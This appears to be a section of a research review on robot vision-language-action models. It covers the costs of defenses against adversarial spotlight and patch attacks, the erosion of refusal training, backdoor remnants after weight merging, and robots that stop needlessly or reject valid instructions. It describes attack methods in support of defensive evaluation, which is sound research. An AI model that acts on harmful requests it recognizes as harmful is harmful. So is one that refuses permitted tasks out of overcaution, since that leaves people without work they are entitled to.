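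Erosion of safety training is plausible because ordinary robot demonstrations contain no refusals. But a robot might also carry out a harmful request because it recognizes the harm but hasn't learned to connect that recognition to its movements, or because the underlying model had little safety training to lose.

Researchers could distinguish these cases by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after robot training, recording its replies both times and its movements after training. If the model stops refusing in words, training has eroded the refusal. If it still refuses in words but moves anyway, the problem is the mismatch described in *BadRobot*. Mixing refusal text into the robot training might help with erosion, while the mismatch calls for training on safe actions.

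### What Google DeepMind says about its robot models

Google DeepMind described its approach in two 2025 reports, and its practice may have changed since. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) says the company further trained Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that reasons about physical scenes, on examples of physical safety. The model performed worse when a prompt asked it to reverse its judgment of desirable and undesirable behavior, but additional training and written rules reduced the effect. The report says its tests provide "some initial assurances" that the safety standards of Google's other models carry over to robots.

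*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that its robot models follow Gemini's policies against content such as hate speech and the disclosure of personal information because they build on Gemini. These policies cover what a robot says. For its movements, the report describes reasoning about safety before acting and separate low-level systems for avoiding collisions, which work while the robot is running.

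*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models judge situations correctly, although the company also uses ASIMOV data to improve its models. The paper also tested "constitutions", written rules for robot behavior, and found that automatically revising one generated constitution raised agreement with the benchmark's answers from 68.7% to 80.6%. ASIMOV-2.0 adds videos and more scenarios based on real injuries. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* points out that ASIMOV asks models to judge scenarios without carrying them out, so a high score doesn't show that a robot arm would stop.

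## What the defenses cost in task performance

All of these defenses, including training a robot to refuse or stop, can make the robot worse at tasks it should do. A model can lose ability because it discards information it needs, forgets earlier skills or becomes too cautious. The usual clean tests can miss all of these losses.

### A robot that stops using color

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) describes an attack on VLA models that uses a spotlight. The attacker can't see the model's weights but can choose the lamp's color, brightness, height and beam width. A search program tried 300 settings in simulation, favoring those that pushed the arm far off course or made the task fail.

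As a defense, they trained SmolVLA, a small open model, with random image augmentation. They varied the images' brightness, contrast, sharpness and saturation, and shifted every hue by up to 180 degrees around the color wheel. They then tested the model under the spotlight and, separately, on images without color. The table gives success rates in percent, each from 500 attempts.

| Suite and training | Normal light | Optimized spotlight | Grayscale images |
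|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, no defense | 81.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spatial, augmentation | 79.4 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| Object, no defense | 89.4 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Object, augmentation | 89.8 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| Long, no defense | 58.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Long, augmentation | 50.2 | 47.2 | 47.8 |

The defense doesn't seem to reduce performance on Spatial or Object, but the 8.2-point loss on Long is too large to be due to chance. The grayscale results also show that the augmented model had learned not to rely on color. This didn't lower its benchmark scores because LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to choose between objects that differ only in color.

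This happens because the hue shifts change the colors in the images but not the instructions or the recorded actions. Suppose a demonstrator picks up a red ball and leaves a blue one. A 120-degree shift around the color wheel turns the red ball green and the blue ball red, but the instruction is still to pick up the red ball, and the recorded action still goes to the ball that is now green. Over many random shifts, the color named in the instruction stops predicting the correct action, so the model learns to ignore it.

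Watanabe and colleagues tested the consequences on a real SO-101 arm. Color didn't matter in the first task, but in the second the robot had to pick a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. They also tested a remedy, ChromaGuard, which uses the same augmentation but leaves hue unchanged. The table gives success rates in percent, from 40 trials per condition for the first task and 80 for the second.

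| Model and training | Color irrelevant: normal | Color irrelevant: spotlight | Red or blue: normal | Red or blue: spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, no defense | 67.5 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| SmolVLA, augmentation | 77.5 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 85.0 | 67.5 | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| π0.5, no defense | 77.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 | 18.8 |
| π0.5, augmentation | 77.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 | 47.5 |
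| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 80.0 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 55.0 |

With ordinary augmentation, SmolVLA's success rate at choosing between a red and a blue ball in normal light fell from 78.8% to 48.8%. About 90% of the failures were choices of the wrong ball. That works out to 39 successes and 37 wrong choices in 80 trials, about what guessing would produce.

ChromaGuard avoided this loss and raised success in normal light to 95.0%, 16 points above the undefended model. That gain is unlikely to be chance, so hardening doesn't always reduce performance. On a harder choice between red and pink, the model succeeded in 82.5% of trials in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight.

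ChromaGuard can only preserve a model's existing ability to tell colors apart. π0.5 chose between the balls almost at random before any defense, and ChromaGuard barely changed that. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from π0.5's pretraining.

The attack results may also overstate ChromaGuard's robustness. On the Object suite, the augmented model did slightly better under the optimized spotlight than under random ones (93.2% vs. 91.6%), possibly because the spotlight was optimized against the undefended model. An attacker who optimized the spotlight against ChromaGuard might do more damage.

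Augmentation trains a model to ignore the features it varies, so engineers should check whether any instructions could depend on those features and include such instructions in the clean test. They should do the same for warnings, because a robot that has learned to ignore hue may miss the difference between a red light and a green one.

### Losing the normal camera view

Training for different camera positions can make a robot perform worse when the camera is in its normal place. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a model on pairs of images, one from the normal camera and one from a displaced camera, and adds a loss term that links the two views.

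Engineers can't record demonstrations from every viewpoint, so the researchers also trained the model on a restricted range. For camera elevation, they trained with only an 8-degree displacement and kept 15 degrees for testing. The method improved performance at viewpoints absent from training, but success from the normal camera fell in both training runs. This drop didn't appear when training covered the full range of test viewpoints, so wider coverage is one remedy. A team that can't widen coverage should at least retest the normal view after training.

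*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang and colleagues) cites work by Waseda, Kurita and Echizen (2026) on "view collapse", a failure that adversarial training can also cause in models that use several cameras. A model could lose a view by learning to rely on the camera that causes the fewest errors in training. It might then do well in clean tests but fail when an object is visible only to the neglected camera.

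Tests with patches can't distinguish an encoder that resists the patch from a policy that no longer uses the patched camera. On the Long suite, the EDPA defense raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with a patch in the wrist camera's view from 48.2% to 90.8%, and either explanation would fit this result. The second is less likely for the EDPA defense than for training that changes the whole policy, because the EDPA defense changes only the encoder and trains it to keep its original features.

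A simple way to check which cameras a model relies on is to cover them one at a time, before and after adversarial training. If covering the wrist camera caused many failures before training but no longer does, the model has probably stopped relying on it.

### Forgetting earlier skills

Fine-tuning can also overwrite what a model learned before, as happened when SAFI's developers left the permitted tasks out of training.

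Ordinary fine-tuning has a milder version of this problem. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on 117 LIBERO tasks and fine-tuned it on one new task at a time. As training went on, the model got better at the new task but worse at 20 of its old ones. With too much training, it began to get worse at the new task too. It also did much worse on the new task when the researchers moved objects, changed the background or added distractions. Tuning the learning rate and the number of steps didn't solve the problem.

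Their remedy, RETAIN, takes a weighted average of the model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

$$\tilde\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.60 afterward, $\alpha = 0.25$ gives 0.30. A small $\alpha$ keeps the merged model close to the original, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fully fine-tuned model. The visual encoder, language backbone and action expert can each have their own $\alpha$, but Yadav and colleagues found that merging only the language backbone is often enough. If the original training data is available, mixing some of it into the fine-tuning improves the result further.

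Experiments with RETAIN on a real Franka arm used two new tasks, wiping a whiteboard (about 50 demonstrations) and putting plates in a rack (about 100). Each task's demonstrations came from a single setting, and the tests used new backgrounds, objects and camera views. On average, RETAIN's success rate in these new situations was about 40% higher than that of the best earlier fine-tuning method.

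Merging needs no extra training, but someone has to choose $\alpha$. For the real arm, Yadav and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in one unfamiliar scene and kept the other unfamiliar scenes for testing. A user would therefore need to run some robot trials outside the training conditions before choosing a value.

RETAIN can also add several skills in succession. Let $\Delta_n$ be the change to the weights from fine-tuning on task $n$. Because each round starts from the previous merged model, $\theta_{\text{ft},n} = \tilde\theta_{n-1} + \Delta_n$, and merging gives

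$$\tilde\theta_n = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\theta_{n-1} + \alpha\,(\tilde\theta_{n-1}+\Delta_n) = \tilde\theta_{n-1} + \alpha\,\Delta_n$$

Earlier updates therefore keep their full strength in the formula. If each round instead started from the original model, merging with $\alpha = 0.5$ would halve every earlier update each time. The robot can still lose earlier skills, because a new update can interfere with them.

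RETAIN was designed to preserve skills, and its use with safety training is untested. Its averaging could reduce a defense's loss in clean performance, but it would also shrink the update that provides the protection. This could weaken the defense, as in SN-TRV, where the plain average of two defense updates protected OpenVLA-OFT much less than the same average at full length. Merging a repaired model with its poisoned predecessor could also bring back part of the backdoor. Engineers would have to choose $\alpha$ using attacked or unsafe test cases as well as clean ones.

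A more promising use of merging is to fine-tune a defended model for a new task, then merge the result with the original defended model. The defended weights would then serve as $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, so merging would move the model back toward both its defense and its old skills.

### Becoming too cautious

A model trained to avoid harm may slow down, take long detours or stop when nothing is wrong. However, SafeVLA reduced safety costs without lowering average success, and ShieldVLA raised safe success further. ShieldVLA's wheeled robot safely completed far fewer tasks, though, when a simple collision signal replaced its danger scores. Tetteh and Fleming's cars may have become safer in heavy traffic partly by driving less.

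Caution affects the success rate only when it makes the robot fail. SafeVLA allows the robot up to 600 steps per episode, so a robot that finishes the task in 400 steps gets the same score as one that finishes in 200.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts, taking 10 seconds for each success and running into a 60-second limit on each failure. After safety training, it still succeeds 95 times, but each success takes 15 seconds:

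| | Success rate | Average time per attempt | Completed tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 12.5 s | 274 |
| After | 95% | 17.3 s | 198 |

The robot completes 28% fewer tasks per hour with no change in its success rate. Averaging the time over successes alone can make a defended robot look faster than it is. If it starts to fail at long tasks, only its quick successes are averaged, so the average needs to include failed attempts too.

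Some of the extra time may be worthwhile, because a slower robot can stop in a shorter distance. Completion time doesn't measure that benefit.

Needless stops are harder to count because someone must judge whether each stop was justified. In a simulator, researchers could let the undefended model continue from the point where the defended robot stopped. If it finishes the task without a violation in repeated attempts, the stop was probably unnecessary. Tests of refusal should likewise report how often a robot rejects valid instructions separately from how often it attempts them but performs them badly. The tests of IVA did not separate the two.

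### How to read a small loss

Many studies report that a defense costs only a point or two of clean success. Whether this means anything depends on the number of attempts. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent attempts, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured success rate. For 95% success in 500 attempts, the margin is 1.9 points, so the interval runs from about 93.1% to 96.9%. At 50% success, which is closer to OpenVLA's results on the Long suite, the margin is 4.4 points.

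A comparison of two models includes the uncertainty of both. If each succeeds about 95% of the time in 500 attempts, each has a margin of error of 1.9 points, and the margin for the difference is $\sqrt2 \times 1.9$, or 2.7 points. A measured loss of one point is compatible with anything from a real loss of 3.7 points to a real gain of 1.7. Reducing the margin for the difference to one point would take about 3,650 attempts per model.

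Researchers can detect smaller differences with the same number of attempts by starting both models from identical scenes and comparing the results scene by scene. Suppose the models get the same result in 480 of 500 scenes. Of the other 20, the undefended model alone succeeds in 15 and the defended model alone in five, so the defended model's success rate is two points lower. If the defense had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. If the researchers instead analyzed the results as two separate sets of attempts, the same two-point difference would fall well within the margin of error.

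Several small losses can also be stronger evidence together than any one of them is alone. Zhang and colleagues measured clean success with the EDPA defense on Goal and Long for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. Success fell in all six cases, by 0.6 to 2.8 points, though each loss could be due to chance. The average loss was 1.7 points, plus or minus 1.8, which is close to the average loss of 1.5 points that Xu and colleagues found on OpenVLA. The EDPA defense probably does reduce clean success slightly.

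Individual changes can be larger than the average. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the defended model failed 3.8 points more often on Spatial and 5.3 points more often on Object, but 4.1 points less often on Goal. With 1,500 attempts per figure, all three changes are larger than their margins of error. The loss on Object is the most relevant for someone whose robot mainly handles new objects.

These margins account only for chance variation between attempts. They don't include differences between training runs, which Jang and colleagues found can be large even when only the random seed changes. They also can't correct for a test that leaves out the affected ability. For example, running more LIBERO attempts would reveal little about whether a robot can choose between a red and a blue ball.

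### When is a defense worth its cost?

Suppose a defense causes $c$ additional failures per 100 clean attempts and prevents $g$ failures per 100 attacked ones. If a share $q$ of all attempts is attacked, the defense raises overall success when

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

In Xu and colleagues' tests of OpenVLA, the EDPA defense raised the average clean failure rate from 25.3% to 26.8% and lowered the failure rate under attack from 100% to 65.8%. With the unrounded averages, the break-even share is

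$$\frac{1.475}{1.475 + 34.225} = 4.1\%$$

The defense therefore raises overall success if more than about one attempt in 24 is attacked. The answer differs among the suites:

| Suite | Added clean failures (points) | Prevented failures under attack (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 3.8 | 60.6 | 5.9% |
| Object | 5.3 | 41.4 | 11.3% |
| Goal | −4.1 | 26.1 | None needed |
| Long | 0.9 | 8.8 | 9.3% |
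| Average | 1.5 | 34.2 | 4.1% |

On Goal, the defended model did better even without an attack. That gain lowers the average break-even share below those of the other three suites. The average clean loss is uncertain by about 1.5 points, so the overall break-even share could be anywhere from zero to about 8%.

The type of attack matters even more. The defended model still failed 96.6% of the time against AGSD patches, so the defense prevented only 3.4 failures per 100 attacked attempts, which raises the break-even share to about 30%. An attacker who knows about the defense would choose such a patch.

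Few robots are likely to be attacked in 4.1% of their attempts. A patch on a robot's workbench affects every attempt until somebody removes it, so that rate corresponds to a patch staying in place for about 15 days a year. If only one attempt in 1,000 is attacked, the EDPA defense lowers OpenVLA's overall success rate by about 1.4 percentage points. For most users, success rates alone are therefore a weak reason to use this defense.

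The calculation leaves out how much harm each failure causes. A failed clean attempt may mean that the robot didn't pick up a bowl, while an attack may send its arm toward a person. If $h_c$ is the average harm of a clean failure and $h_a$ that of a failure under attack, the break-even share becomes

$$q > \frac{c\,h_c}{c\,h_c + g\,h_a}$$

If failures are equally harmful with or without an attack, the defense reduces total harm only when more than 4.1% of attempts are attacked. If failures under attack are ten times as harmful as other failures, that threshold falls to 0.4%. If one attempt in 1,000 is attacked, failures under attack have to be about 43 times as harmful as other failures for the defense to break even.

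In Watanabe and colleagues' spotlight tests, failures differed in severity. On the Long suite, in attempts that failed because of the light, the arm's largest deviation from its normal path averaged 84 cm without a defense and 40 cm with augmentation. Augmentation made errors smaller as well as less frequent, but the formula above does not account for the difference in size because it treats a failure as equally harmful with and without the defense. Distance is only a rough measure of harm, since a small movement with a knife can be worse than a large one through empty space.

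The calculation also ignores harm in successful attempts, which LIBERO doesn't measure.

### Training compute and data

The defenses also differ greatly in how much compute they need for training. The table lists the reported requirements, but GPU counts and training times aren't directly comparable because the hardware differs.

| Method | Reported training | Data or equipment |
|---|---|---|
| ChromaGuard, SmolVLA on a real arm | 100,000 steps, about 2 days on one RTX A5000 | 50 or 240 demonstrations, depending on the task |
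| ChromaGuard, π0.5 on a real arm | 100,000 steps, about 42 hours on one RTX Pro 6000 | The same demonstrations |
| EDPA defense | 50,000 steps per policy | Images and instructions, no recorded actions |
| SN-TRV | No training of the target policy | Policies that already have a defense |
| RETAIN | Ordinary fine-tuning, then averaging | About 50 to 100 demonstrations on a real arm |
| SafeVLA | 15 to 25 million simulated steps per task on eight H100s | A simulator that detects harm |
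| SafeDojo | 32 GPUs for policy training | 1,500 recorded attempts per suite, half with collisions |

Augmentation adds the least training time for someone who is already fine-tuning a model. In simulation, Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA for about 114 hours per model with or without augmentation, and ChromaGuard added no significant time.

SN-TRV saves compute only when a company has several policies to protect. Its two source policies need 50,000 steps each. For ten policies, including those two, the total is 100,000 steps, compared with 500,000 if each gets its own EDPA defense. SN-TRV's protection against old patches is slightly weaker.
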